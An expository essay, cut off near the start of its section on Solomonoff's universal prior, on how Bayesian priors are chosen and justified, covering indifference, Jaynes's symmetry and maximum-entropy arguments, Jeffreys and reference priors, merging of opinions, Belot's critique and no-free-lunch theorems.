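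Which prior scores better depends on what happened. Beta(1,1) gives 9 heads in 10 tosses 7.3 times the probability that Beta(50,50) does, but for 5 heads Beta(50,50) gives the higher probability, by a factor of 2.6. As the tosses continue, the ratio between two such priors levels off instead of growing without limit. It approaches the ratio of the densities they gave to the coin's true chance of heads, which for a fair coin is about 8 in favour of Beta(50,50).

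A high score on one event is also weak evidence that a prior was reasonable. If the optimistic lottery player happens to win, his log loss is 0.11, while someone who gave him one chance in a hundred million has a loss of 18.4. But if each of them applies the same probability to all hundred million tickets, exactly one of which wins, the optimist's total loss is about 230 million and the other person's is about 19. Most people would call the second comparison the fair one because they regard the tickets as alike. The winner could reply that his ticket was always special, and no one could refute him from the scores alone.

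## Deriving a prior from ignorance

Most people think every lottery ticket is equally likely to win because they know of no reason to favor one. Several mathematicians and physicists have tried to turn this kind of ignorance into a rule for calculating a prior. If such a rule worked, two people who knew nothing relevant would have to start from the same probabilities, whatever their personal opinions.

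### Equal weights

The oldest rule is the principle of indifference, named by the economist John Maynard Keynes. If you have no reason to favour any of n possibilities, you give each a probability of 1/n. This works well for dice, cards and lottery tickets, where everyone agrees on what the possibilities are. For a continuous quantity, such as a length, the natural extension is to give equal probability to ranges of equal size.

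Treating all possibilities alike can give different probabilities depending on how you describe the possibilities. *Simplicity and indifference*, by Schwarz, discusses an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, the cube factory. The factory makes cubes with sides of at most 1 foot, and you know nothing else about them. How probable is it that the next cube has a side of at most 1/2 foot? If you treat all lengths alike, the answer is 1/2. But you could equally describe the cubes as having faces of at most 1 square foot. A side of 1/2 foot gives a face of 1/4 square foot, so treating all areas alike gives 1/4. Treating all volumes alike gives 1/8.

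In general, a uniform prior over the k-th power of the side L gives L the density kLᵏ⁻¹, and the answer is (1/2)ᵏ. Length, area and volume correspond to k = 1, 2 and 3. Each of these quantities determines the other two, so the three descriptions contain the same information but lead to different priors. The coin has a similar problem, since weighting all sequences of tosses equally leads to very different forecasts from weighting all numbers of heads equally.

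### Jaynes's argument from symmetry

In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), Jaynes argues that people had been indifferent between events when they should have been indifferent between problems. If two versions of a problem differ only in details that the problem doesn't specify, they should have the same answer.

His test case was a puzzle that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. If someone draws a chord of a circle at random, how likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? The answer is 1/2 if the chord's distance from the centre is uniform, 1/3 if its angle at the circumference is uniform, and 1/4 if its midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle.

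Jaynes imagined a person tossing long straws at a circle on the floor. The puzzle does not mention which way the observer faces, so the density of the chord's midpoint can depend only on its distance r from the centre. The puzzle does not give the size of the circle either. A straw that crosses a small circle also crosses any larger circle around it, and the density should have the same shape for both. This leaves only densities of the form

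f(r) = q rᵠ⁻² / (2πRᵠ)

where R is the radius and q is any positive number. The chord is longer than the triangle's side if its midpoint is within R/2 of the centre, which has probability (1/2)ᵠ. So q = 1 gives Bertrand's 1/2 and q = 2 gives his 1/4, while the distribution behind the 1/3 answer does not have this form. Finally, the puzzle leaves out the circle's exact position. Jaynes shows that the density stays the same when the circle moves slightly only if q = 1, so his answer is 1/2. He and a colleague then threw broom straws at a 5-inch circle, and 128 successful tosses agreed closely with the predicted distribution of chord lengths.

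Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, replies that Jaynes had described straw-tossing mathematically and then confirmed the description by tossing straws. Drory derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the same symmetries by changing how the chord is chosen. In one version, he stands a pointed stick on the circumference and lets it fall. The stick can only make a chord in a circle that passes through the point where it stands, so "moving the circle" now means turning it about that point. The symmetry then makes all angles of fall equally likely, which gives a 1/3 probability that the chord is longer than the triangle's side. In Drory's 700 trials, the stick fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords, or 33.9%, were longer than the side. Symmetry can therefore help to find the distribution only after someone has specified how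 the chords are made.

The cube factory is harder still for Jaynes's method. His argument about size implies that the cubes with sides below a given limit should look like a scaled-down copy of the factory's whole output. Every density kLᵏ⁻¹ has this property, so the argument allows 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Nothing here corresponds to moving the circle, because lengths have a natural zero. Jaynes could not solve a similar puzzle about a mixture of water and wine that is at least half wine. The probability that it is at least three-quarters wine is 1/2 if the proportion of wine is uniform, but 1/3 if the ratio of water to wine is uniform. He suspected that this puzzle leaves so much unstated that no distribution could have all the symmetries it implies.

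### Maximum entropy

Jaynes had another method for people who know something but not enough to fix a distribution. The entropy of a set of probabilities is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally probable. Jaynes's rule is to choose the probabilities with the highest entropy among those that are consistent with what you know.

In his best-known example, you learn that the long-run average of a die's throws is 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5. Many distributions have this average. In one of them, the die lands on 4 half the time and on 5 half the time, but the entropy is only 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and you have no evidence that the other four faces never come up. Maximising the entropy with the average fixed at 4.5 makes each face about 1.45 times as probable as the one before. This distribution has an entropy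 of 1.61, compared with 1.79 for a fair die.

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

Maximum entropy is hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule. Before you learn a die's average, maximum entropy gives each face 1/6, so the probability of throwing a 1 or a 6 is 1/3. That probability rises to 0.40 if the average is 4.5, and it rises for every other average except 3.5. But under conditioning, your current probability must equal the weighted average of the probabilities you expect to have after learning something. If none of those probabilities is below 1/3, they can average 1/3 only if they are all exactly 1/3. So a person who plans to use maximum entropy for any average must already be certain that it will be 3.5. Defenders of the method answer that the average is a constraint on the probabilities, not an observation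 to condition on. A forecaster who calculated the average from observed throws may find this hard to accept.

Applied to sequences of coin tosses with no constraint, maximum entropy makes all sequences equally probable, so a predictor using this prior never learns from past tosses. Applying maximum entropy to the coin's chance of heads, θ, avoids this. But the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on the scale used to describe it, so different scales can give different priors, as in the cube factory problem. Jaynes dealt with this by measuring entropy relative to a background density, which he had to obtain from a symmetry argument.

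### Jeffreys priors and the plan of the experiment

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys looked for a rule that would give the same prior whichever scale people used. His prior is

p(θ) ∝ √I(θ)

where I(θ) is the Fisher information, a measure of how well the data can distinguish θ from values close to it. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains why this works. When someone switches from θ to another scale, such as θ², the square root of the Fisher information changes by the same factor as a probability density. The probability of any given range of coins therefore stays the same.

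For one toss of a coin, the logarithm of the likelihood changes with θ at a rate of 1/θ if the toss lands heads and −1/(1 − θ) if it lands tails. The Fisher information is the average of the squared rate:

I(θ) = θ × 1/θ² + (1 − θ) × 1/(1 − θ)² = 1/[θ(1 − θ)]

The Jeffreys prior for a coin's probability of heads, θ, is proportional to 1/√[θ(1 − θ)], which is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. Ten tosses contain ten times as much information about θ as one toss, but the prior has the same shape in both cases. After 9 heads in 10 tosses, the Jeffreys prior gives heads a probability of 9.5/11, or 0.86, on the next toss, while the uniform prior gives 0.83.

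A Jeffreys prior depends on the likelihood, so the cube factory doesn't have one until someone specifies how they will measure the cubes. Suppose an inspector uses a ruler whose typical error is the same for every cube. The Fisher information about length is then constant, so the prior is uniform over length and the probability is 1/2. If she instead weighs the cubes on scales with a constant typical error, the prior is uniform over volume, because weight is proportional to volume. The probability changes to 1/8, even though she learned nothing about the factory by switching instruments.

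With the coin, the prior depends on when the experimenter plans to stop. If she tosses until she has seen h heads, she will need h/θ tosses on average. Each toss contributes information of 1/[θ(1 − θ)], so the total is h/[θ²(1 − θ)], and the prior, which is proportional to its square root, is proportional to 1/[θ√(1 − θ)]. If she stops after a fixed number of tails instead, θ and 1 − θ are swapped in the formula.

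| Plan | Jeffreys prior, up to a constant | Chance of heads after 9 heads and 1 tail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after 10 tosses | 1/√[θ(1 − θ)] | 9.5/11 ≈ 0.864 |
| Stop at the 9th head | 1/[θ√(1 − θ)] | 9/10.5 ≈ 0.857 |
| Stop at the 1st tail | 1/[(1 − θ)√θ] | 9.5/10.5 ≈ 0.905 |

The likelihood of the recorded tosses is θ⁹(1 − θ) under all three plans, and the experimenter's plan doesn't affect the coin. By Jaynes's own standard, people with the same information about the coin should have the same prior, so these three priors can't all represent ignorance about it.

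The statistician James Berger defends such priors in *The case for objective Bayesian analysis* (2006). He accepts that they break the rule that stopping plans should not matter, but thinks objectivity makes sense only relative to a frame of reference, which in statistics is the model. He adds that the stopping plan usually has a tiny effect, which is fair for large experiments. But after a single toss that lands heads, someone who planned one toss gives heads on the next toss a probability of 0.75, while someone who planned to toss until the first head gives it 0.67.

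### Reference priors

In 1979, José Bernardo proposed choosing the prior from which the data can be expected to teach the most. He measured learning by how far the posterior moves from the prior, averaged over the possible data:

expected gain = average over D of Σ P(H | D) log [P(H | D) / P(H)]

Someone certain that a coin is fair expects to gain no information from a toss. Someone with the uniform prior expects to gain 0.28 bits from one toss, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The highest possible expected gain from one toss is one bit, which requires a prior that gives probability 1/2 to a two-headed coin and 1/2 to a two-tailed one. One toss would then reveal which coin it is, but this prior hardly represents ignorance about coins. Bernardo's method therefore considers what happens as the experiment is repeated without limit. For the coin, the result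 is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2).

Jeffreys's rule and the reference method can give different priors when there are several unknowns. Suppose you take two readings from a normal distribution and don't know its mean μ or standard deviation σ. Applying Jeffreys's rule to both unknowns at once gives a prior proportional to 1/σ². Whatever the two readings are, this prior gives a probability of 0.71 that μ lies between them. But each reading is equally likely to be above or below μ, so over many such pairs μ will lie between the readings only half the time. The reference prior, which is proportional to 1/σ, gives the correct probability of 0.5.

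To get this result, the statistician has to rank the unknowns by how much they matter to the analysis. Berger notes that in a normal model the reference prior for learning about μ differs from the one for learning about μ/σ, so a person who wanted to know both would have two priors for the same pair of unknowns. Recent papers still use reference priors. *Bayesian inference of risk differences for multi-group bilateral data* (2026) derives one because its model has so many unknowns that Jeffreys's rule becomes hard to apply. The calculation is often difficult, and *Variational inference for approximate objective priors using neural networks* (2025) trains networks to approximate the prior with the highest expected gain. *Inferential Models* (2026) accepts that such priors often give excellent answers, but warns against treating them as objective descriptions of ignorance. In one of its examples,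 two unknowns have three different priors, one for each order of ranking and one for treating them together.

Many of these priors are also not probability distributions. The prior 1/σ adds up to infinity over all positive values of σ, and no constant can scale it down to one. Statisticians call such a prior improper but use it anyway, because after enough data the posterior usually, though not always, adds up to one. *Objective Bayesian inference for the Dhillon distribution* (Ramos, Achire Quispe and colleagues, 2025) derives three objective priors for the same model, and one of them, the maximal data information prior, leads to an improper posterior, which gives no usable probabilities.

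Cutting the prior off at some large value K makes it add up to one, but Berger warns that this can merely hide the problem, because the conclusions may then depend heavily on K. In a blog post about the paper, also titled *The case for objective Bayesian analysis* (2006), Gelman objected that Berger unnecessarily privileged some improper priors. Gelman preferred vague priors that do add up to one.

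Improper priors can cause a subtler inconsistency, the marginalisation paradox. Berger's example concerns the correlation ρ between two measurements. With one popular improper prior, the posterior for ρ depends on the data only through the sample correlation r, and the distribution of r depends only on ρ. Some prior for ρ alone, combined with r, should then give the same posterior, but no such prior exists. Proper priors never cause this. Berger was reluctant to give up the improper prior because its intervals for ρ contain the true value exactly as often as they should. A reference prior for this problem avoids the paradox.

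### Berger and Goldstein

Berger's paper appeared in the journal *Bayesian Analysis* together with Goldstein's *Subjective Bayesian Analysis* (2006), which argues that priors should express the considered judgement of people who know the subject. Berger's case was mostly practical. He did not claim to have a complete theory of ignorance, and he thought a fully coherent one was unattainable.

In 1999, a psychiatrist named Mossman asked Berger how to calculate the uncertainty in a diagnosis. This depends on three proportions: how common the disease is, and how often the test comes back positive in people with and without it. Berger suggested giving each proportion its Jeffreys prior and drawing 10,000 samples from the posteriors, which Mossman did in a spreadsheet. They then tested the method on simulated data, with 20 observations for each proportion. For a disease affecting one person in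 ten and a test that was right 90% of the time, the 95% intervals missed the true answer in 4.7% of trials. A standard non-Bayesian method missed in only 0.2%, so its intervals were much too wide.

Asking experts for priors had gone less well. Berger once worked on a model of vehicle fuel economy with about 3,000 unknowns, some of which had effectively no data. The engineers needed extensive training, and at first different experts' distributions almost never overlapped. He thought most applied work had too little expert time to elicit priors for more than a few unknowns.

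Goldstein was happy to use automatic priors as a convenience. His reply, *Subjectivity and objectivity in Bayesian statistics* (2006), objects mainly to the word "objective". He thought people outside statistics would take it to mean that any reasonable person must accept the conclusion, when it meant only that the analyst had left out personal judgement. He compared this to advertising a money-back guarantee and then refusing refunds. He preferred the name "formal Bayes" and would call a result objective only if every reasonable prior led to roughly the same conclusion.

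He also thought good average performance was the wrong goal in an important case. Suppose a new drug passes a standard trial, but very similar drugs have proved dangerous. He doubted that a regulator would license it on the grounds that the method's mistakes balance out over many unrelated drugs.

Another commentator, Kass (2006), asked in *Kinds of Bayesians* whether an analysis with an automatic prior could mean anything except an approximation to someone's beliefs. Goldstein had not seen any other meaning that made sense to him. Berger said in his *Rejoinder* (2006) that such an analysis shows what the data can teach a person with minimal prior information. But the priors in the coin table all have some claim to represent minimal information, and they give different answers. Mossman's simulations don't settle this either. They show that the method is reliable for that kind of problem,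 but a prior can be reliable in this sense without matching what anybody knows.

O'Hagan (2006), in *Science, subjectivity and software*, called objective Bayesian methods a "dangerous heresy", though he admitted that his language was deliberately dramatic. Fienberg, in *Does it make sense to be an "objective Bayesian"?*, called the search for the objective prior fruitless. Berger conceded that statisticians had known for about 30 years that the Jeffreys prior for a covariance matrix was bad. He was looking for good priors one problem at a time, mainly for the 99% of users who would never be sophisticated Bayesians. He described himself as "a complete subjective Bayesian" on how a person should reason.

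### Judging a prior together with its likelihood

Gelman had already come to doubt priors meant to contain no information. In *Bayes, Jeffreys, Prior Distributions and the Philosophy of Statistics* (2009), he wrote that choosing among them is notoriously hard and that some have strong, unwanted consequences. He recommended weakly informative priors, which rule out absurd values but otherwise let the data largely determine the conclusions.

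*The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) illustrates this with a published claim that beautiful parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the proportion of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive parents than among other children, with a standard error of 3.3 points. But the proportion of girls among babies is stable at about 48.5%, and usually differs between groups of parents by half a point or less. The conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the prior includes this knowledge.

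| Prior for the difference | Estimated difference | Probability that beautiful parents have more girls |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8 points | 99% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 points | 0.2 points | 64% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.1 points | 0.007 points | 53% |

Gelman and colleagues point out that a uniform prior on any other reasonable scale would give practically the same result, so this problem differs from the cube factory's. Under the uniform prior, a difference of 20 points is as plausible as a difference of 0.2. The prior would do little harm if the true effects were 5 points or more, because 3,000 people would then be a large sample.

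How much the choice of prior matters also depends on the data. Gelman and colleagues consider an experiment with 75 trials. If 40 succeed, the uniform and Jeffreys priors both give a 0.53 chance of success on the next trial. If all 75 succeed, the chance that the next trial fails is 1 in 77 with the uniform prior and 1 in 152 with the Jeffreys prior. That difference would matter to someone deciding whether to rely on a safety device.

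Priors that are weak for each unknown separately can be highly informative about many unknowns together. Suppose a model has 100 coefficients, each with an independent standard normal prior. The square root of the sum of their squares then has a 95% chance of being between 8.6 and 11.4, so the prior almost rules out nearly all of the coefficients being close to zero. According to Gelman and colleagues, reference and maximum entropy priors don't reliably solve this problem, because their justification relies partly on having plenty of data about each unknown.

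Their argument also complicates scoring priors by the probability they gave to the data. For an unknown whose size is typically about 1, widening the prior's standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 barely changes the posterior but divides the probability of the data by about ten. Two analysts using these priors could therefore make nearly identical forecasts after seeing the data, even though one prior scored ten times worse than the other.

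Gelman and colleagues suggest simulating data from the prior and the likelihood together, before looking at the real data, and checking whether the results look plausible. A very wide prior for the difference between groups of parents would often generate populations with sex ratios far outside anything demographers have recorded, so an analyst could reject it before seeing the survey. But she would need to know roughly what sex ratios are like, so the check can't help the ignorant person the principle of indifference was meant for.

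## How far evidence makes the choice of prior irrelevant

If no rule picks out the right prior, it would help if the choice stopped mattering once there was enough data. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage used this idea to answer the complaint that personal probabilities are too subjective for science. He considered people who disagree about a finite list of statistical hypotheses and share a growing random sample. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, describe his result as two results in one. Each person almost certainly becomes nearly sure of the true hypothesis, and so they come to agree. Statisticians often describe this by saying that the data "wash out" the prior.

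The result requires the true hypothesis to be on the list, everyone to give every hypothesis a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and the hypotheses to make different predictions about the data. Later theorems relax some of these conditions, but a short calculation is enough to show the effect of a bad prior.

### The price of a low prior

Suppose a forecaster averages the predictions of several hypotheses and gives one of them, H, a prior weight of w. Her probability for a whole sequence of observations x, written M(x), is a weighted sum with one term for each hypothesis. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as H's term:

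M(x) ≥ w × P(x | H)

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the probabilities into total log losses:

forecaster's total loss ≤ H's total loss + log(1/w)

With logarithms to base 2, losses are measured in bits. If w is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, the forecaster's total loss exceeds H's by at most 20 bits, however many predictions she makes. If H assigns probability 1 to everything that is then observed, she can give the actual outcome a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times.

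For example, suppose she gives a prior of 2⁻²⁰ to the coin having two heads and otherwise thinks it is fair. The coin keeps landing heads. Each head is twice as probable with a two-headed coin as with a fair one, so each toss doubles the odds on two heads. The odds start at about a million to one against, are even after 20 tosses, and are about a thousand to one in favour after 30. She loses 19 bits over the first 20 tosses and only one more bit over all later tosses combined.

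Each toss provides less evidence when the hypotheses make more similar predictions. The number of tosses needed is roughly 20 bits divided by the average evidence per toss, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

| True chance of heads | Average evidence per toss against a fair coin | Tosses to overcome odds of 2²⁰ to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 bits | 38 |
| 0.6 | 0.029 bits | 690 |
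| 0.51 | 0.00029 bits | 69,000 |

The bound on total loss holds for every sequence, even if H is false. If H is true, Hutter shows that the forecaster's probabilities also converge to the true ones. He proves that the expected sum of the squared distances between them, over all steps, is at most the natural logarithm of 1/w, which is 13.9 for a weight of 2⁻²⁰. Because this sum is finite, the distances must shrink towards zero. Hutter (2006) notes in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* that, for Solomonoff's universal prior, this upper limit is proportional to the length of the shortest program for the true hypothesis.

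A coin's chance of heads can be any number from 0 to 1, and a continuous prior gives each single number zero weight, so Hutter counts the combined weight of all the values close to the true one. After n tosses, the chance of heads can be estimated only to within about 1/√n, and values that close together predict about equally well. Their combined weight shrinks as n grows, so the extra loss grows as half the logarithm of n for each unknown quantity.

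If a fair coin lands heads in exactly half of 1,000 tosses, a forecaster with a uniform prior loses 4.7 bits more than someone certain that the coin is fair. After a million tosses, half of them heads, she loses 9.6 bits more. With a Beta(50,50) prior, she would lose 1.7 bits more after 1,000 tosses and 6.6 bits more after a million. The difference in loss between the two priors stays at about 3 bits, while the total loss under either prior grows to about a million bits.

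### Merging of opinions

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people can come to agree about the whole future as well as the next observation. Let P and Q be their probabilities over infinite sequences. After n observations, their disagreement is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event E:

dₙ = sup over E of |P(E | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(E | x₁, …, xₙ)|

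The theorem is:

if Q ≪ P, then dₙ → 0 with Q-probability 1

The condition Q ≪ P ("Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P") means that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. In *Merging and testing opinions*, Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) give the theorem two interpretations. If Q is another person's opinion, the two people come to agree. If Q is the process that produces the data, P's predictions eventually become accurate. They also show that the condition is essentially necessary.

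The coin forecasters with Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50) priors meet the condition in both directions, because both give positive density to every chance of heads between 0 and 1. The forecaster who is certain the coin is fair doesn't meet it with either of them. He gives probability 1 to the long-run proportion of heads being exactly 1/2, while they give this probability 0 because 1/2 is a single value on a continuous scale. No number of tosses changes these probabilities, so dₙ stays at 1, even if the coin is fair and all three come to make almost the same prediction for the next toss.

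The condition can also hold in only one direction. Suppose a fourth forecaster gives half her prior to the coin being exactly fair and spreads the other half uniformly over the possible biases. She rules out nothing allowed by the forecaster who is certain the coin is fair, so he is sure that she will come to agree with him. She thinks there is only an even chance that they will agree, because he will never change his mind if the coin is biased.

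Agreement about the whole future can take a long time. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture with code, simulates a sceptic with a Beta(1,8) prior and an optimist with a Beta(8,1) prior. Their first forecasts of heads are 0.11 and 0.89, and the coin's true chance of heads is 0.65. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are only about 0.01 apart. But dₙ, the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event, has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23, because they still disagree about the precise long-run proportion of heads. dₙ shrinks roughly as 5.85/√n, so reaching 0.01 would take about 340,000 tosses.

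The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't strictly apply to this simulation, because it allows exceptions that have probability zero, and both priors give probability zero to a long-run proportion of exactly 0.65. The opinions merge here because of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which both posteriors approach the same normal distribution.

Cisewski and colleagues suggest that people who rule out each other's hypotheses should each replace their prior with a mixture that gives some weight to everyone else's. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem then applies, even if each person keeps almost all the weight on their own prior. The forecaster who is certain that the coin is fair could give the uniform prior a weight of one in a thousand, though he would then no longer be certain.

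### When more data do not help

Conditioning can never raise a probability of zero, and even a moderate prior can give some values zero probability. Suppose an analyst is sure that a quantity is greater than 3. If it is really 2.5, more data will usually make her more confident that it is just above 3. In *Continuing the discussion on truncation, Bayesian convergence and testing of priors*, an exchange on Mayo's blog, a commenter named Matloff complained that Bayesians promise that data will make the prior irrelevant without mentioning this exception. He added that their textbooks are full of priors that exclude values in this way. Another commenter replied that nobody had ever claimed a posterior could settle on a value that the prior excluded.

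A third commenter pointed out that the analyst could reserve a tiny probability, such as one in a million, for values below 3. If the quantity is above 3, this adds less than two millionths of a bit to her loss. If it is below 3, the low weight adds about 20 bits, whereas without the reserve her extra loss would grow with every observation.

Someone choosing a prior can't give positive probability to every value of a continuous quantity, because there are too many values. This doesn't matter for coins and dice. Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) describes a theorem that David Freedman proved in 1963 for processes with a finite number of outcomes. With probability one, the posterior converges on the true chances if they are in the prior's support, meaning that the prior gives positive probability to every region around them, however small.

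When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, as when someone counts events with no upper limit, a prior can fail to converge to the truth even if its support includes the truth. Freedman showed that for any two hypotheses about such a process, some prior has the first in its support but converges on the second when the first is true. In one mathematical sense of "most", most priors that cover the whole space of hypotheses converge to the truth only if the true hypothesis belongs to a negligible set. Other priors always converge to the truth, but a statistician has to choose them carefully.

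Persi Diaconis and Freedman found similar failures in 1986 in a more familiar problem, estimating a quantity from measurements whose errors follow an unknown symmetric distribution. They used a natural-looking prior over error distributions. For some true error distributions, the posterior never settles on the right value, however many measurements there are.

The bound on log loss suggests the problem is that a prior may put plenty of weight on hypotheses that are close to the truth about common outcomes, but too little on hypotheses that predict nearly as well as the truth. Hypotheses of the first kind can still incur a large log loss whenever a rare outcome occurs.

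Sometimes the data can't distinguish between the hypotheses. In Belot's example, someone hears the results of a series of coin tosses and has to work out which way the coin is biased and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will reveal the bias, but her opinion about the denomination will never change. Data may also fail to correct an agent that chooses what to observe, or one whose prior excludes the true hypothesis.

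### Belot's complaint

The convergence theorems hold "with probability one", and that probability comes from the forecaster's own prior. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) notes that, on a Bayesian reading, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem means that a forecaster *believes* her forecasts and someone else's will converge. The philosopher Belot thinks this certainty is a fault.

An agent sees a sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic. Any finite opening is compatible with either answer. She is open-minded if, whatever she has seen so far, some continuation would raise her probability that the sequence is periodic to at least 1/2 and another would lower it below 1/2. Someone could then construct a sequence on which she never stops changing her mind. He shows her a repeating pattern until she thinks the sequence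 is probably periodic, and then irregular digits until she thinks it probably isn't. Then he repeats everything so far until she changes her mind again, and so on.

Belot proves that almost all sequences, in a topological sense of size, make an open-minded agent keep changing her mind forever. Yet her prior gives the set of these sequences probability zero, so she must be certain that she won't fail in this way. Belot objects to this certainty rather than to the failure itself, since every other method of answering the question also fails on many sequences.

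Cisewski and colleagues reply that Belot's measure of size also gives strange results in ordinary cases. By that measure, the sequences in which the proportion of heads settles on any value form a negligible set. In a typical sequence, the proportion swings forever between values near 0 and values near 1. Someone who gave every negligible set probability zero would have to be certain of these swings, and no data would change her mind. *Pride and Probability* finds that convergence to the truth is topologically typical for several natural classes of problems, but every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it isn't typical.

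In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) answers Belot by denying that rationality requires countable additivity. Countable additivity is the rule that the probability that one of infinitely many mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. The standard convergence theorems rely on this rule, and an agent who drops it can admit that her opinions may never converge to the truth.

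But she may also be unable to learn. Cisewski and colleagues describe an agent who thinks a coin is fair until some unknown toss, after which it will land heads either 10% or 90% of the time. She is certain that the change will happen, but gives probability zero to its happening at any particular toss. Whatever she sees, she remains sure that the change is still to come, and her probabilities for 10% and 90% stay at 1/2 each. Gong et al. argue that the modest opinions that Elga and *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* propose can even lead to certainty in a false hypothesis.

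Dropping countable additivity also makes it harder to expose a fraud. Pomatto and colleagues consider an expert who announces probabilities for all future events and a tester who checks them against what happens. If the expert may announce opinions that violate countable additivity, an ignorant expert can choose his announcement at random in a way that will probably pass any test an honest and informed expert would probably pass. If the tester accepts only opinions that would merge with every opinion compatible with them, some tests can catch an ignorant expert.

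Mathematicians are still working out which guarantees survive without countable additivity. In 2021, Nielsen published two conditions meant to ensure that posteriors converge at a uniform pace outside a set of sequences whose probability can be made as small as one likes. In *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026), Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe construct a counterexample that meets both conditions. Its posteriors converge with probability one, but not at a uniform pace. They take no side on Belot's complaint.

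His complaint matters less for someone who only wants good predictions, because the log(1/w) bound holds even on sequences the forecaster considers improbable. On the sequence that keeps her changing her mind about periodicity, her loss still exceeds that of any hypothesis in her mixture by at most log(1/w), where w is the prior weight she gave that hypothesis.

### No guarantee by a given date, and no free lunch

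Convergence theorems often don't specify how long convergence takes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), a paper on AI safety, relies on one that applies when a predictor considers a countable list of theories and gives the true one a positive prior. With probability one, the true theory then eventually becomes the most probable and stays so. The theorem gives no limit on how many observations this takes, which matters if the predictor has to prevent harm soon.

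No finite amount of data makes the choice of prior irrelevant. Suppose a predictor has seen a thousand ones. The hypotheses "ones forever" and "a thousand ones, then zeros" both gave these data probability 1, so the data leave the odds between them unchanged. If the prior strongly favoured the second, the predictor will confidently expect a zero. Seeing another one would rule out that hypothesis, but the prior may also favour "two thousand ones, then zeros" over "ones forever".

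A prior can also prevent learning altogether. Under the uniform prior over all binary sequences, the probability that the next digit is 1 is still 1/2 even after a thousand 1s. David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem extends this point to machine learning. Every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside its training data when that error is averaged equally over all the ways of labelling the possible inputs.

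Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1, and an algorithm has seen the labels of five. The other three can have any of eight combinations of labels. Whatever the algorithm predicts, it gets an average of 1.5 of the three labels right across these combinations. An algorithm that extends the pattern in the five examples therefore does no better on average than one that predicts the opposite. By log loss, learning is harmful here, because any forecast other than 1/2 has a higher expected loss.

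The conclusion that no way of learning is better than any other depends on the theorem's equal weighting of all labellings, which is a strong assumption. For a thousand coin tosses, the uniform prior over sequences gives a probability of more than 99.8% to between 450 and 550 heads. It also gives almost no probability to sequences with patterns that a learner could exploit. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs are more than 20 bits shorter than a sequence of n binary digits, so fewer than one sequence in a million can be compressed by more than 20 bits. Someone who expects the world to contain any regularities has no reason to use this prior.

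The theorem shows that data alone can't justify a prediction. Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that many standard algorithms aren't designed to work from data alone. The user also supplies a model, meaning a set of hypotheses to choose from, and the algorithm's guarantee is relative to that model. The log(1/w) bound is a guarantee of this kind, since it compares the forecaster only with hypotheses in her mixture.

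In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), Micah Goldblum, Marc Finzi and colleagues argue that real datasets are far more compressible than uniformly random ones and that neural networks are likewise biased toward simplicity. They found that even untrained language models with random weights tend to generate simple sequences, and that networks designed for images could compress data from apparently unrelated fields. If most real problems share such regularities, one inductive bias can do well on many of them, even though no bias does better than another on average across all conceivable problems.

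## Weighting hypotheses by simplicity

If real data are as compressible as Goldblum and colleagues found, a good prior should favour sequences that follow simple rules. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior in a 1960 report and developed it in a 1964 paper. According to an obituary, *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he wanted a completely general theory of inductive reasoning that would avoid the shortcomings of Carnap's. His universal prior is the most ambitious candidate for a machine's objective prior, because it covers every pattern a computer could produce and requires no knowledge of the subject. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter argue that it solves the problem of induction.

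### Feeding random bits to a computer

A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer, and a universal Turing machine can imitate all the others. Solomonoff's theory requires a universal machine that reads a stream of 0s and 1s and writes another stream, which it can't erase. Suppose you choose each input digit by tossing a fair coin. The universal prior of a sequence x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x.

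The coin produces any particular program of ℓ digits with probability 2⁻ˡ, where l is the length ℓ. Many programs may produce x, so you add up their probabilities:

M(x) = sum over programs p that produce x of 2^(−length of p)

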